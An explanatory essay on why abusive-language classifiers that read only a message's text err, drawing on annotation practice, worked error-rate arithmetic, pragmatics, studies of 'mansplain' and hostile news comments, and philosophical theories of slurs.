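# Why Abusive Language Classifiers That Read Only the Text Fail: Discourse, Satire and Homonyms

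## What content-only classifiers do and the case against them

An abusive language classifier is a program that sorts online messages into abusive and harmless ones. Websites use these programs to remove posts or flag them for a human moderator. Most are content-only classifiers, which label a message using only its text. Critics argue that the text is often not enough. For example, someone on a Reddit forum for Honda owners wrote that "the t-slur is dying on me lol". Here "t-slur" replaces a derogatory word for a transgender person that car owners also use as short for "transmission". On a forum whose members despise transgender people, the same sentence would be a joke about a death. In *Enriching Abusive Language Detection with Community Context*, Kurrek, Saleem and Ruths (2022) present the Honda comment alongside one from such a forum, where the word did refer to a person.

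Fortuna, Domínguez and colleagues (2022) point out in *Directions for NLP Practices Applied to Online Hate Speech Detection* that a classifier does harm both when it misses hateful posts, which then stay online, and when it flags inoffensive ones, which silences people. They add that both errors harm marginalized communities most.

"Abusive language" is an umbrella term for insults, threats, harassment, bullying and hate speech. Hate speech is abuse that targets people for belonging to a group, such as a race, a religion or a sexual minority. "Toxicity" is an even looser term. *Toxicity Detection* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2020) adopts an earlier definition of a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Researchers draw the lines between these categories differently. *Understanding Abuse* (Waseem, Davidson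 and colleagues, 2017) found messages that counted as hate speech under one team's guidelines but only as offensive under another's.

### How researchers build and score a classifier

Hate speech is rare in a random sample of messages, so researchers building a dataset usually search for it. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, surveyed 135 hate speech datasets and found that 73 relied on keyword or hashtag searches, often for slurs. Such datasets contain a lot of explicit abuse and comparatively few ordinary conversations in which the same words are harmless.

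Annotators then label the messages. Commonly three people judge each one and the majority decides. In most datasets they see the message by itself, without the post it answers or the name of the forum. Pavlopoulos and colleagues listed ten public datasets in 2020, and in seven of them the annotators had no context. According to *Graphically Speaking* (2025), most datasets still treat comments in isolation, both when people label them and when programs learn from them. Wang and colleagues found nine datasets whose makers threw out the messages that annotators disagreed about. That tidies the data but probably also removes many of the messages for which context would have mattered.

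Next, a program learns which features of the text predict the label. In logistic regression, one of the simpler methods, every word or short run of words has a numerical weight. The program adds up the weights in a message to get a sum *s*, then converts it into a probability of abuse, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). A sum of zero gives a probability of one half, and a large positive sum gives a probability close to one. Training adjusts the weights so that the probabilities fit the annotators' labels as closely as possible. If a slur occurs mostly in messages that annotators called abusive, its weight grows, and eventually the word can push a message over the threshold almost by itself. Later classifiers often start from BERT, a neural network that Google trained on general text, which represents each word using the words around it. This captures a word's meaning much better, but a content-only classifier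 still uses only the words in the message.

Finally, researchers run the classifier on messages that they held back from training and compare its output with the annotators' labels.

Cohen's kappa, a common agreement score, measures how much annotators agree beyond what chance would produce. Suppose two annotators label the same 100 messages. They agree that 20 are abusive and 60 are harmless. They disagree on the other 20, of which each calls 10 abusive. They therefore agree on 80% of the messages. Each calls 30% of messages abusive, and two people labelling at random at that rate would agree 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58% of the time. Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the largest possible agreement beyond chance, which here gives (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58) = 0.52. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Waseem and colleagues put the typical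 range for hate speech, harassment and offensive language at about 0.60 to 0.80.

Suppose a third person settles the disputed messages, leaving 30 abusive and 70 harmless. A classifier flags 34 messages, 24 abusive and 10 harmless. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it labels abusive, 10 of 70, or 14%. F1 combines the share of flagged messages that are abusive (24 of 34) with the share of abusive messages that the classifier flags (24 of 30). It is twice the number of correct flags divided by the sum of all flags and all abusive messages, or 48/(34 + 30) = 0.75.

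Now suppose that 8 of the 30 "abusive" messages were jokes between friends, which nobody could have known without the earlier posts, and that the classifier flagged all 8. The test counts those flags as correct, but people who had read the conversations would label the messages as not abusive. Under their labels, there are 22 abusive messages instead of 30, and only 16 of the same classifier's 34 flags are correct. Its F1 drops to 0.57, and its false positive rate rises to 18 out of 78, or 23%.

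A test set labelled without context cannot reveal errors that come from lacking context, because the annotators lack the same information as the classifier. Where that information would have changed the answer, both tend to make the same mistake, which the test counts as correct. A larger test set of the same kind would not help, and neither would a high kappa, since two annotators who have not seen the conversation can agree on the wrong label. Fortuna and colleagues give the example of three annotators who all agree that cats are better than dogs. Their agreement score is perfect, but they have recorded only a shared taste. Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021), in *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, had people label the same tweets with and without the preceding ones, and concluded that the high scores on standard tests "may be overly optimistic".

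### Where the text and the meaning come apart

Context is anything outside the message that bears on its meaning. The nearest kind is the conversation. "Great argument!" reads as praise on its own, but in an example from Pavlopoulos and colleagues it answers a comment calling somebody "inherently stupid". Speaker and listener matter too. *COBRA Frames* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "your English is very good", which is a compliment from a language teacher to a student and an implied insult from a white man to a non-white colleague. The community also matters, and in the Honda example it determines almost all of the meaning.

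Some context is not on the website. Fortuna and colleagues note that annotators may interpret a message using what they know about a group's history, its conflicts and the stereotypes about it. Much of this falls under what linguists call discourse, meaning language as particular people use it, with the social and political assumptions they bring to it.

Several familiar features of language make a content-only classifier's task harder.

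*Homonyms* are word forms with unrelated meanings, here one abusive and one innocent. Drivers use the t-slur to mean a gearbox, and skateboarders use it to mean a "transition", a curved part of a ramp. People can also turn an innocent word into a slur. Waseem and colleagues cite forum users who wrote "skypes" to mean Jews, a usage that any list of offensive words would miss.

*Sarcasm* is saying one thing to convey roughly its opposite, usually to criticize or mock. Waseem and colleagues cite a gushing comment about a woman's "breathtaking" intelligence that was mocking a beauty pageant contestant's poor answer. *Satire* imitates or exaggerates a view to mock it, so a good satire of bigotry uses bigots' vocabulary.

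*Reclaimed use*, also called appropriative use, is the non-derogatory use of a slur by members of the group it targets. Whether a use counts as reclaimed depends partly on who is speaking, which the text may not reveal.

Finally, *using* a word differs from *mentioning* it. Someone who insults a person with a slur uses it, while the Reddit commenter who wrote that the t-slur "is a slur please don't use it" only mentioned it. Programs that confuse the two flag people who are objecting to abuse, which is the problem named in the title of *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024). The paper also warns that a speaker can quote an ugly remark as a way of making it.

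### Three claims and two kinds of error

Kurrek and colleagues argued briefly against content-only classifiers in their 2022 paper. They wrote that the assumption that one can assess a comment from its text alone "neither holds in theory nor in practice", because discourse determines linguistic structures, and social, historical and political context shapes discourse. For this they cited a 2017 article by Judith Bridges on the word "mansplaining". They added that even human annotators struggle with satire and homonyms when they lack the broader context, citing their own earlier corpus of Reddit comments containing slurs, described in *Towards a Comprehensive Taxonomy and Large-Scale Annotated Corpus for Online Slur Usage* (Kurrek, Saleem and Ruths, 2020).

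That passage runs together three claims, and they need different evidence:

- **Principle:** text cannot fix meaning, however good the reader. This is a matter for linguistics and the philosophy of language.
- **Readers:** people misjudge messages when they see only the text. Experiments can settle how often, by showing the same posts with and without context.
- **Classifiers:** content-only classifiers fail in practice, and fail for this reason. Here one has to look at the errors that classifiers actually make and find out what caused them.

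None of these claims implies the next. Text alone might not determine a message's meaning in principle, yet readers might be unsure about only one message in a thousand. Readers might often misunderstand messages without context, while most classifier errors have some other cause.

The claim about classifiers therefore depends on distinguishing two kinds of error. A *missing-context error* is a wrong label on a message whose text does not contain enough to settle its meaning. A *misreading error* is a wrong label on a message that a careful reader could judge correctly from the text alone. Menini and colleagues give a likely example of a missing-context error, a tweet reading "Those damn victims...they're the worst!" It was an ironic reply to news about a university trustee's sympathy for victims of sexual abuse. Without that news, a reader can suspect irony but can hardly be sure.

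Misreading errors are just as easy to find. In 2020 Kurrek and colleagues ran some of their Reddit comments through Perspective, a widely used classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores each message's toxicity from 0 to 1. A comment telling someone that the t-slur is a slur, and that they were "ignorant as hell", scored 0.953. The comment is rude, so a high score is not absurd, but anyone who took it for an attack on transgender people would have misread it. A clearer case is "she makes me happy to be gay", which Kurrek and colleagues gave in 2022 as a phrase that classifiers are liable to get wrong. A reader can tell that it is harmless without seeing the rest of the thread. The training data is probably to blame. In one corpus of Wikipedia comments that Kurrek and colleagues discuss, annotators had labelled 58% of the comments containing "gay" as toxic, against 10% of all comments.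 A program that learns from such labels will treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity.

Better training data or a more capable model can fix misreading errors without changing the classifier's input, but fixing missing-context errors requires more information. If most of the mistakes are misreadings, the claim that content-only classifiers fail because they lack context is wrong or at least overstated.

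Showing that a classifier improves when it receives context also isn't enough to show that the text was insufficient. In their 2022 experiments, Kurrek and colleagues found that adding the name of the forum reduced false positives. In one of the comments this corrected, the writer began by applying the t-slur to themselves and went on, "some of us are actually really cool". A careful reader would have got that right from the text alone, so the forum's name made up for the classifier's weak reading.

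The two kinds of error are not always easy to tell apart. The Honda comment is a borderline case, since people tend to say "dying on me" about machines. Neither label applies to some other messages, because informed readers still disagree about them. Researchers who study annotators distinguish this kind of disagreement from missing context. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023) lists missing context as a separate cause, alongside cases where annotators fill the gap with different guesses. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) reports that Sandri and colleagues had earlier separated careless labelling, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity, and found that subjectivity was the dominant cause of disagreement about offensive language. A disagreement over taste or values does not show that anyone lacked context, so it is not evidence for the critics.

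Perspective and its contemporaries learned a single task from labelled messages, and that generation is going out of use. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as Perspective's last day and cites falling demand for a standalone tool. Some moderators now use general-purpose language models, which can follow written rules and take in the thread and a description of the community. In the support thread *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a reply on behalf of the forum-software maker Discourse recommends such a tool because it adapts to each community. A language model that receives only the message is still a content-only classifier. It may misread far fewer messages, but it receives no more information than the older programs did.

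## The linguistic argument that meaning depends on discourse

The claim that text alone does not determine meaning goes back to a distinction between what a sentence means and what a speaker does with it. Anyone who knows English knows what "I'll see you tomorrow" means, but whether it is a promise, a threat or small talk depends on who says it to whom and what has happened between them.

### From the sentence to the speaker

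The philosopher J. L. Austin developed this point in lectures at Harvard in 1955. People use sentences to promise, warn, order and apologize, and Austin called the act a speaker performs in saying something its *illocutionary force*. The words alone do not determine the force. "I now pronounce you married" marries a couple only if the speaker has the authority to marry them, and a warning fails if the listener doesn't recognize it as one. Speakers also use sentences to threaten and degrade people. An abuse classifier therefore has to identify the act a speaker performed, and a content-only classifier has to do this from the sentence alone.

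Paul Grice, another philosopher, explained in 1975 how listeners work out what a speaker means but doesn't say, which he called an *implicature*. People in a conversation expect one another to say enough, say what they believe, stay relevant and be clear. When a remark seems to fall short, the listener looks for a meaning that would explain it. In Grice's best-known example, a teacher recommends a former student for a philosophy job by writing only that the student's English is excellent and his attendance regular. Since the teacher must know that the reader wants more than this, the reader concludes that the student is no good at philosophy.

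This inference depends on the words, the shared expectations and the facts of the situation. In a report on a child learning English, the same sentence would be praise. A speaker can also cancel an implicature without contradiction, as the teacher could have done by adding that the student was also a brilliant philosopher. People who hint at something hateful can therefore deny it afterwards, because they never said it.

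Speakers use signals such as intonation, rhythm and choice of dialect to show how they want others to take their words. The anthropologist John Gumperz called these signals *contextualization cues*. In one of his cases, Indian and Pakistani women newly hired at a British airport's staff cafeteria offered customers "gravy" with a falling tone, which was a normal way of making an offer where they came from. British customers expected a rising tone and thought the women rude, even though both sides understood the word. Online writers have no tone of voice, so they use "lol", capital letters, hashtags and odd spellings instead. These cues are part of the text, but they help only readers who know the conventions.

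### Bridges on "mansplain"

People also comment on how they and others speak. "He didn't sugarcoat it" describes how someone else spoke, and "what I meant was" corrects the speaker's own words. Linguists call this *metapragmatics*, after pragmatics, the study of how meaning depends on context. Kurrek and colleagues cited an article on metapragmatics for their claim that discourse determines linguistic structures.

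In *Gendering metapragmatics in online discourse*, Bridges (2017) examined 200 Twitter and Facebook posts that used the word "mansplain". The word blends "man" and "explain", and women typically use it to criticize men who talk down to them. Bridges found several other uses. Some people applied it to themselves as a precaution, as in "Not trying to mansplain but…". Others turned it against the people who use it, treating it as a weapon for silencing men.

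Whether somebody has mansplained also depends on facts outside the words. De Rycker (2022) connects mansplaining to Grice's expectation that speakers say the right amount, because the man explains something unnecessarily. If a man explains how a contract works, a new client may be grateful, but the same sentences may insult a woman who has practised contract law for twenty years.

The 2017 study tested no classifiers, and "mansplain" is not a slur. Its 200 posts show that people use the same word in opposite ways, which reflect their beliefs about how men and women should talk to each other. This is a good argument against lists of offensive words but a much weaker one against classifiers that read the whole message, because the rest of a post often reveals how the writer is using the word. For example, "Not trying to mansplain but…" is clear on its own. The study illustrates the claim that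 meaning depends on discourse, but the support for that claim comes from the older theories of Austin, Grice and Gumperz.

The setting matters more in some cases from Bridges's later paper, *Explaining -splain in digital discourse* (2021), which looked at Twitter and Tumblr posts with related words such as "whitesplain" and "thinsplain". Several of the posts came from arguments about an incident in New York's Central Park in May 2020. A Black birdwatcher had asked a white woman to leash her dog, and started filming her. She said she would call the police and tell them "there's an African American man threatening my life".

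Taken literally, her sentence means that she will report being in danger. Many people who watched the video heard a threat against the man. They were thinking of how American police treat Black people, and some mentioned Emmett Till, a Black 14-year-old whom white men murdered in 1955 after he allegedly whistled at a white woman. Kurrek and colleagues had this kind of social, historical and political context in mind, but it didn't produce agreement. One commenter thought the call was very unlikely to get anyone hurt, and others accused him of whitesplaining. They were arguing about the same well-known incident, and more context would probably not have settled the matter.

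The journal published replies to the 2021 article. Lutzky and Lawson (2022), in *Discussing -splain*, pointed out that people who use a "-splain" word both describe what somebody said as an explanation and accuse them of having no business giving it. They also warned against firm conclusions, since Bridges had discussed only a handful of examples, all centred on the United States.

In *Languaging in the age of Meta* (2022), the philosopher Barbara Fultner objects to the idea that "mansplain" has acquired a second, opposite meaning. Fultner argues that people who use the word for women silencing men are misusing it, and compares them to Humpty Dumpty, who told Alice that his words meant whatever he wanted them to mean. If everyone talked like that, people who disagreed could no longer have a meaningful debate. The same point limits the case against content-only classifiers. Words have public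 meanings that individual speakers can't change at will, so readers can always learn something from a message's text.

Fultner also disagreed with Bridges about a tweet that described feminism as "a bunch of gals thinking up new words" and blaming men for their troubles. Bridges had offered it as an example of people treating "mansplain" as a word that silences men. Fultner found no such claim in it and called the tweet a form of mansplaining. Both scholars knew what the tweet was replying to, so missing context doesn't explain their disagreement.

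Bridges (2023), in *The instability of meaning in metapragmatic neologisms*, replied that the analysis was meant only to describe what people do with these words. Bridges added that insults can become labels people choose for themselves, and the reverse. "Gay" and "queer" were once slurs, and the people they targeted reclaimed them. Activists once proudly called themselves "social justice warriors", but their opponents now use the term to mock them. A classifier that learned from old messages may therefore misjudge new ones. Bridges also wrote that it is hard to convey the force of an utterance through a text box to an imagined audience, but accepted that people usually understand each other.

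### Hostile comments under news stories

Studies of online hate use text closer to what classifiers process. *Online Hate Speech in the European Union* (Assimakopoulos, Baider and Millar, 2017) reports on an EU-funded project that collected readers' comments on news about migrants and LGBT people. The researchers read each comment together with the article it responded to. In Malta, they found that most people who were hostile to these groups expressed their hostility indirectly.

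A Maltese article reported that a court had fined a Libyan man €80 and given him a conditional discharge for breaking the glass top of a desk at the agency for asylum seekers. A reader commented that the local taxpayer would pay for the police, the court and the legal aid, and finished with "Way to go!" Someone who saw only the comment could tell that the praise was sarcastic, because it follows a complaint, but not that the comment concerned a migrant. Even with the article, the comment is borderline. Assimakopoulos and colleagues read it as strong frustration with government policy and only a weak sign of hostility to migrants.

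In a Danish example, the context affects how serious the comment is. Somebody wrote "Instant justice" to "bogus refugees" below an article about Hungary's plan to fence out refugees, and added a link to a video. The words are hostile, but by themselves they could be a demand for quick deportations. YouTube had removed the video by the time the researchers followed the link, but they worked out from what remained of its title that it had probably shown truck drivers in Calais beating migrants. If so, the commenter was calling violence against refugees justice. The case also shows that context can disappear before anyone reviews a comment.

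Other comments in the book are indirect but need little or no outside information. One reader thanked "the geniuses" who had agreed that Malta should sign the Dublin II convention, an EU agreement on which country handles an asylum claim. The reader made the irony clear in the next sentence by complaining that other countries wanted Malta to fingerprint immigrants, which would make it easier to deport them back to Malta. Another reader, commenting on a gay couple's civil union, wrote that swans mate for life, "male and female, not male and male". The comment contains no insult, but its disapproval is obvious without the article. An indirect comment can be hard for a program to interpret even when the text contains everything a careful reader needs.

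A content-only classifier can also learn much of the social and historical background that its critics mention. Baider and Gregoriu, in *Annotating linguistic features of extreme narratives*, describe moderation rules that allow "migrants are filthy" but require deleting "migrants are filth", because comparing migrants to dirt is a well-established racist metaphor. A program could learn this rule from examples and apply it to the text alone, because the history is attached to the wording. The classifier still lacks facts about the particular message, such as who wrote it and what it was replying to.

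Interpreting a comment can also require local knowledge. In Cypriot newspapers, "refugees" may mean Cypriots displaced in 1974. Millar, Baider and Assimakopoulos report in the project's chapter on methods that the Cypriot team had to separate articles about them from articles about the refugees of 2015. In Malta, a search for "black" returned a popular article about Darth Vader. Communities also differ in how openly they express hostility. *Covert hate speech*, a study of irony in Greek and Greek Cypriot comments, cites earlier research that found the Greek comments more openly insulting, so a moderator used to Greek comments might miss hostility in Cypriot ones. A program could learn these local habits, but it would need to know where a comment came from to apply them.

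Some disagreements about hostile comments have more to do with definitions than with context. In *Annotating for Hate Speech*, Assimakopoulos, Vella Muskat and colleagues (2020) returned to the Maltese material, a set of 2,239 comments. One commenter had written that Malta did not have the room "to keep receiving these people". The phrase "these people" separates migrants from the Maltese "us", but whether that makes the comment hate speech depends on the definition used. The researchers therefore replaced the single question of whether a comment was hate speech with a series of more specific ones. In a pilot test, annotators agreed more often under the new scheme, even without more context.

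None of this research shows how often context determines whether a message is abusive. Its purpose was to explain how particular comments work, and Millar and colleagues say they do not claim their collections are representative.

### A minimum error rate

A little probability theory makes the argument precise. Suppose that people post the same text *t* in many different contexts, and that it is abusive in a share *p(t)* of them. A content-only classifier sees the same input every time, so it has to treat every case alike. If it labels the text abusive, it is wrong whenever the context makes it harmless, which happens with probability 1 − *p(t)*. If it labels the text harmless, it is wrong with probability *p(t)*. The best rule chooses the label that is right more often, and its probability of error is

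min(*p(t)*, 1 − *p(t)*).

Labelling the text at random doesn't help, because the resulting error rate is a weighted average of the two probabilities and can't be lower than the smaller one.

The lowest possible error rate over all messages, called the Bayes error, is the average of this quantity, weighted by how often people post each text. More training data or a larger model can bring a content-only classifier closer to the Bayes error, but not below it.

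Suppose people post the words of the Honda forum comment ten times, nine times about a gearbox and once about a person. Then *p* is 0.1, the best label is "harmless", and the classifier is wrong one time in ten. On a website with only car forums, *p* and the error rate would both be practically zero. The floor therefore depends on the mix of messages a website receives as well as on the language.

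Suppose a website receives 1,000 posts. For 950 of them, the text alone is enough to tell whether the post is abusive, and the classifier labels them all correctly. The other 50 are ambiguous, each with a probability of *p* = 0.3 of being abusive. The best rule labels all 50 harmless and on average misses 15 abusive posts, so the minimum error rate is 1.5%. If 300 of the 1,000 posts were ambiguous in the same way, the expected number of errors would rise to 90, or 9%.

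The same errors look worse when measured by F1, because abuse is rare. Suppose 85 of the unambiguous posts are abusive in both cases. With 50 ambiguous posts, the classifier flags 85 of 100 abusive posts and nothing else, for an F1 of 0.92. With 300 ambiguous posts, it flags 85 of 175, and its F1 falls to 0.65.

The website can choose which kind of error to make. If it considers missing an abusive post three times as bad as wrongly flagging a harmless one, it should flag all 50 ambiguous posts. By that measure, wrongly flagging 35 harmless posts is less bad than missing 15 abusive ones (35 against 3 × 15 = 45). But the number of errors rises from 15 to 35, and all of them now affect people who did nothing wrong.

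The floor is above zero if people post even one text abusively at some times and not at others. Such texts clearly exist, so the critics are right in principle, but their claim is very weak because almost any sentence could be cruel in some setting. "Lovely weather today" could be a taunt to someone whose house has just flooded. If that happens once in 100,000 uses, the sentence adds practically nothing to the floor. Linguistic theory explains how the same words can be abusive in one place and harmless in another, but only measurement can show how often this happens.

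The calculation also makes two simplifications. Most messages longer than a few words occur only once, so nobody can count how often the same text was abusive. For these, *p(t)* has to mean the probability that an ideal reader, who knows everything about the language and what people usually post on the website, would give from the text alone. The calculation also assumes that every message has a correct label once the context is known, which the arguments about Central Park show isn't always true.

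### How much context the text contains

One objection to the critics is that a message usually contains clues to its own context, which are a written form of Gumperz's contextualization cues. In the Honda comment, the clue is "dying on me". The complaint about taxpayers shows that "Way to go!" is sarcastic. Another of the Danish comments depicts immigrants asking for money in misspelled Danish, and the spelling alone shows that the writer is mocking them.

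The objection is right, as the same calculation shows. Any extra information, whether from the forum's name or from another sentence in the same post, divides the ambiguous posts into smaller groups, and the classifier can then choose the best label for each group. Suppose that 20 of the 50 ambiguous posts contain some telling phrase, and that *p* is 0.6 for those and 0.1 for the other 30. There are still 15 abusive posts on average. If the classifier flags the 20 and leaves the 30, it wrongly flags 8 harmless posts and misses 3 abusive ones on average, so it makes 11 errors instead of 15.

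Extra information never raises the minimum number of errors, but it doesn't always lower it. If *p* were 0.45 for the 20 posts and 0.2 for the 30, "harmless" would remain the best label for both groups and there would still be 15 errors. A clue, including context from outside the message, reduces the errors only if it changes the best label for some posts.

The minimum error rate therefore tends to be lower for longer messages than for short ones. A better classifier gets closer to that minimum but doesn't change it. If a weak classifier gets the swan comment wrong, that is a misreading error. Some of the mistakes that people blamed on missing context when classifiers were cruder will turn out to be misreading errors too.

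The objection is weakest for short messages, which are very common on social media. A two-word reply has little room for clues. Bridges observes that Twitter's 280-character limit encourages people to invent words that pack a lot of meaning into a small space. Fultner replies that this makes it harder to work out exactly what a writer means, because readers can't tell which associations the writer had in mind.

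People can also leave out the clues on purpose. Assimakopoulos and colleagues suggest that the Maltese commenters may have been indirect because they feared seeming intolerant. Someone who expects a moderator has another reason to be indirect. If they choose a phrase that most people use innocently, the best rule for a classifier that reads only the text is to allow it, and the writer can rely on the intended readers to understand it.

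## Whether a slur offends in every context

The claim that context decides whether a message is abusive is most disputed for slurs. Many people think some words are offensive no matter who says them or why. If they are right, a program could find offensive uses of slurs from the text alone, simply by detecting the words. Philosophers of language disagree about why slurs offend, and some of their theories support this view.

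People may call a slur "offensive" because the word has a contemptuous meaning, because it hurts somebody who reads it, or because the speaker is abusing someone. These don't always go together. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pejorative Language* gives the example of someone who uses the n-slur at a Ku Klux Klan rally, which derogates Black people even if nobody there takes offence. Conversely, a gay man may flinch when he overhears two gay friends jokingly call each other the f-slur, although neither is abusing anyone.

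### Theories of why slurs offend

*Slurs, Inflammatory Language, and the Specificity* (Jeshion, 2025) describes a division between content views, on which a slur conveys something derogatory, and non-content views, which explain the offence in some other way.

Christopher Hom proposed a content view in 2008, on which a slur's derogatory force is part of its meaning. According to Hom, calling someone an ethnic slur means roughly that they deserve discrimination because their ethnicity gives them bad qualities. Racist institutions and stereotypes give the word this meaning, so it doesn't depend on the speaker's intentions. On this view, someone who uses the slur affectionately still says something derogatory, and what they say is false, since nobody deserves discrimination for their ethnicity.

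Hom thinks that a sentence can contain a slur without being derogatory. One example is a sentence saying that institutions that treat Chinese people as "[slur]s" are racist, which Hom considers true and harmless because the speaker uses the slur's meaning to describe racism. Similarly, somebody who reports another person's slur isn't responsible for the contempt in it, and a satirist who gives a slur to a bigoted character doesn't assert what the character says. Hom also thinks that a group that reclaims a slur changes the word's meaning for its own members. So even if derogation is part of a slur's meaning, a program has to read the rest of the sentence and sometimes know who wrote it. Kurrek and colleagues took the main categories for their Reddit corpus from Hom.

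Anderson and Lepore (2011), in *Slurring Words*, deny that a slur's meaning explains the offence. They point out that saying a man is *not* a "[slur for Jews]" offends people as much as saying that he is, although a derogatory meaning should do no harm in the denial. Offence at quoted slurs is even harder to explain by meaning, because a quoted expression contributes only its form. So it is true that "bachelor" has eight letters and false that "unmarried man" does, although the two expressions mean the same. Yet people take offence at quoted slurs, and newsreaders say "the N-word" even when viewers would know that they were only quoting.

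Anderson and Lepore conclude that slurs are simply prohibited words. People who respect the prohibition take offence when someone breaks it, whatever the rest of the sentence means. Members of the targeted group usually impose the prohibition, but others have to accept it. In 1988 Jesse Jackson called for people to stop using the word "black", but many African Americans had positive associations with it, and the attempt failed.

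On this theory, someone who uses a slur while reporting another person's words also breaks the prohibition. Suppose John says that, according to Eric, a "[slur for women]" ran for president in 2008. Eric may have said "woman", so the sentence shows only that John was willing to use the slur. Satire doesn't automatically excuse a slur either. The comedian Andy Dick once said the n-slur on stage as a commentary on another comedian's outburst of racial slurs, and nobody laughed. For reclaimed slurs, Anderson and Lepore suggest that the prohibition exempts members of the group, much as sanctions exempt medical supplies. They reject the idea that the word has gained a second, friendly meaning, because then outsiders could use it too.

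This theory is the most favourable to a text-only rule, because if neither quotation nor satire excuses a slur, a program that looks for the word will usually be right. The escape clause is a large exception, though, because it depends on who is speaking. Anderson and Lepore also accept that some uses in teaching don't slur anyone.

A prohibition can't fully explain why slurs offend. Language Log's *Unmasking Slurs* notes that people often treat the n-slur like a strong vulgarity, as if saying it were enough to cause offense. But swear words are also taboo, and most don't derogate a group. The obvious reason for prohibiting slurs in particular is what speakers do with them.

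Lepore later developed a related theory with Una Stojnić, summarized in *The Evolving Understanding of Slurs* (Stojnić and Lepore, 2025). They trace the offence to a slur's "articulations", the sounds or spellings people use to produce the word. This could explain a 1999 case in which the head of a city office in Washington resigned after an outcry over his use of an old word for "stingy", which sounds like the n-slur but is unrelated to it. Antony (2025), in *A Defense of Lexical Accounts of Slurs*, replies that a sound offends people because they recognize it as a particular word. Hom's reply includes two cases that a rule based on form alone would get wrong. The rule would flag a Mandarin word for "that" because it sounds like the n-slur, and would miss "Monday" when racists use it as a code for the slur.

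Geoffrey Nunberg and Renée Bolinger locate the offence in the speaker's choice of a slur over the neutral names that English has for the same group. According to Nunberg, as Tenchini (2021) explains in *Words in Motion*, the speaker signals that they belong with the people who use the word to disparage the group. Bolinger holds that listeners can infer the speaker's attitude to the group from the choice. This explains why good intentions don't prevent offence, since listeners usually have only the choice of word to go by.

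The choice to use a slur reveals different things depending on the speaker's reasons. A landlord who writes that "a [slur]" wants to rent the flat could have used a neutral word. A witness repeating the landlord's message in court and a satirist imitating the landlord both have good reasons to use the slur. Friends who routinely call each other by the word need not be expressing contempt. On this view, a slur is good evidence of a hostile attitude but not proof of one. A text-only rule would be right when readers can tell from the message why the writer chose the slur, or when innocent reasons are rare.

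Claudia Bianchi and Robin Jeshion have both studied reclaimed slurs. Bianchi compares reclaimed use to irony. Members of the targeted group echo what bigots say while making it clear that they reject it, and a satirist does much the same. Someone who reports a slur also repeats another person's word, but may not show disapproval. An echo works only if the audience recognizes it, which is easy among friends and much harder for a stranger who reads one post. *Call me by my name* (Bianchi, 2024) emphasizes what speakers do with slurs and how this shapes people's identities, rather than what the words mean.

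Jeshion thinks that successful reclamation gives a word a new meaning. "Queer" came to express pride, and outsiders can now use it respectfully, but they still may not use the reclaimed n-slur, which expresses solidarity among Black people. A program could therefore learn from the text alone that "queer" is usually harmless, but it couldn't classify the n-slur without information about the speaker. This explanation doesn't cover satirists, who need the slur's old meaning for the joke to work, or people who report a bigot's words.

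### How people rate the same slur in different settings

Researchers have tested some of these theories by asking people how offensive they find sentences. Tenchini analysed a questionnaire in which 121 Italian undergraduates judged an Italian equivalent of the f-slur. When "Ann" called "Paul" by the slur, 84% of the students considered her offensive or very offensive towards him. When "John" reported that Ann had said Paul was one, only 34% thought the same of John, and 33% thought he wasn't offensive at all. Asked which of the two was more offensive, 66% chose Ann, 4% chose John, and 29% considered both offensive.

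Tenchini concludes that the results fit neither Hom's theory, on which only Ann is to blame, nor Anderson and Lepore's, on which John is. Anderson and Lepore could answer that the students blamed Ann because they assumed she had used the slur herself. But if slurs offend people because using them breaks the prohibition, it is hard to see why so many excused John.

Cepollaro, Sulpizio and Bianchi (2019), in *How bad is it to report a slur?*, found a similar pattern in online studies in Italian. Reporting a slur made it less offensive but not harmless. They had presented the work at a conference as *That's what he said* (Bianchi, Cepollaro and Sulpizio, 2018), which describes how participants rated words and sentences from 1 to 7. They were surprised that slurs seemed more offensive than ordinary insults on their own but less offensive in sentences such as "Peter is a …". They suggest that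 in a sentence the slur also provides information, for example that Peter is gay.

*Slurs in quarantine* (Cepollaro, Sulpizio and colleagues, 2023) compared reports of a remark that quoted the whole sentence, put only the slur in quotation marks, or used no quotation marks. Every version was less offensive than the original remark. For slurs, but not for ordinary insults, a report without quotation marks was more offensive than a full quotation. The researchers suggest that people use quotation marks to distance themselves from the slur.

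These experiments are evidence against flagging every message that contains a slur, but not evidence that a classifier needs information from outside the message. "Ann said" and the quotation marks are part of the text, so a classifier that overlooks them makes a misreading error.

The speaker's identity is a better example of missing context. In *Perceptions of Racial Slurs Used by Black Individuals Toward White Individuals*, O'Dea and Saucier (2020) studied reactions to a Black person addressing a White person with the n-slur, in its usual form or the "-a" variant. For comparison, the speaker used "buddy", a common insult or a slur for White people. Participants viewed the reclaimed slurs quite positively. One of the two studies had Black participants. The other had 324 White participants, who read a short story about the encounter, according to ZME Science (2020).

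Two other experiments reversed the roles, with a White speaker and a Black listener. White observers found the n-slur less offensive between friends than between strangers, and the "-a" variant less offensive than the usual form. A classifier could detect the spelling, but the text might not show that the two people were friends. Because the observers were White, their ratings can't show how Black readers would react.

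How offensive a slur is also depends on the status of the group it targets. In *What else can you expect from a crappo?*, Tannenbaum describes an experiment with "crappo", an invented slur for people called Creative Developers. Participants found the word significantly more offensive if they believed that the group had low status. The word had no history and nobody had prohibited it, so neither history nor prohibition can explain the difference. A classifier might learn the status of real groups, like other social background, from its training data.

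Other evidence supports people who find slurs hurtful in any setting. PsyPost's *When reclaiming derogatory language goes wrong* covers a study in which slurs in short audio clips upset participants even when the setting implied that the speakers were being playful or supportive. The clips didn't increase participants' internalized homophobia or make them feel less powerful. Antony also points out that reclaimed slurs can still offend.

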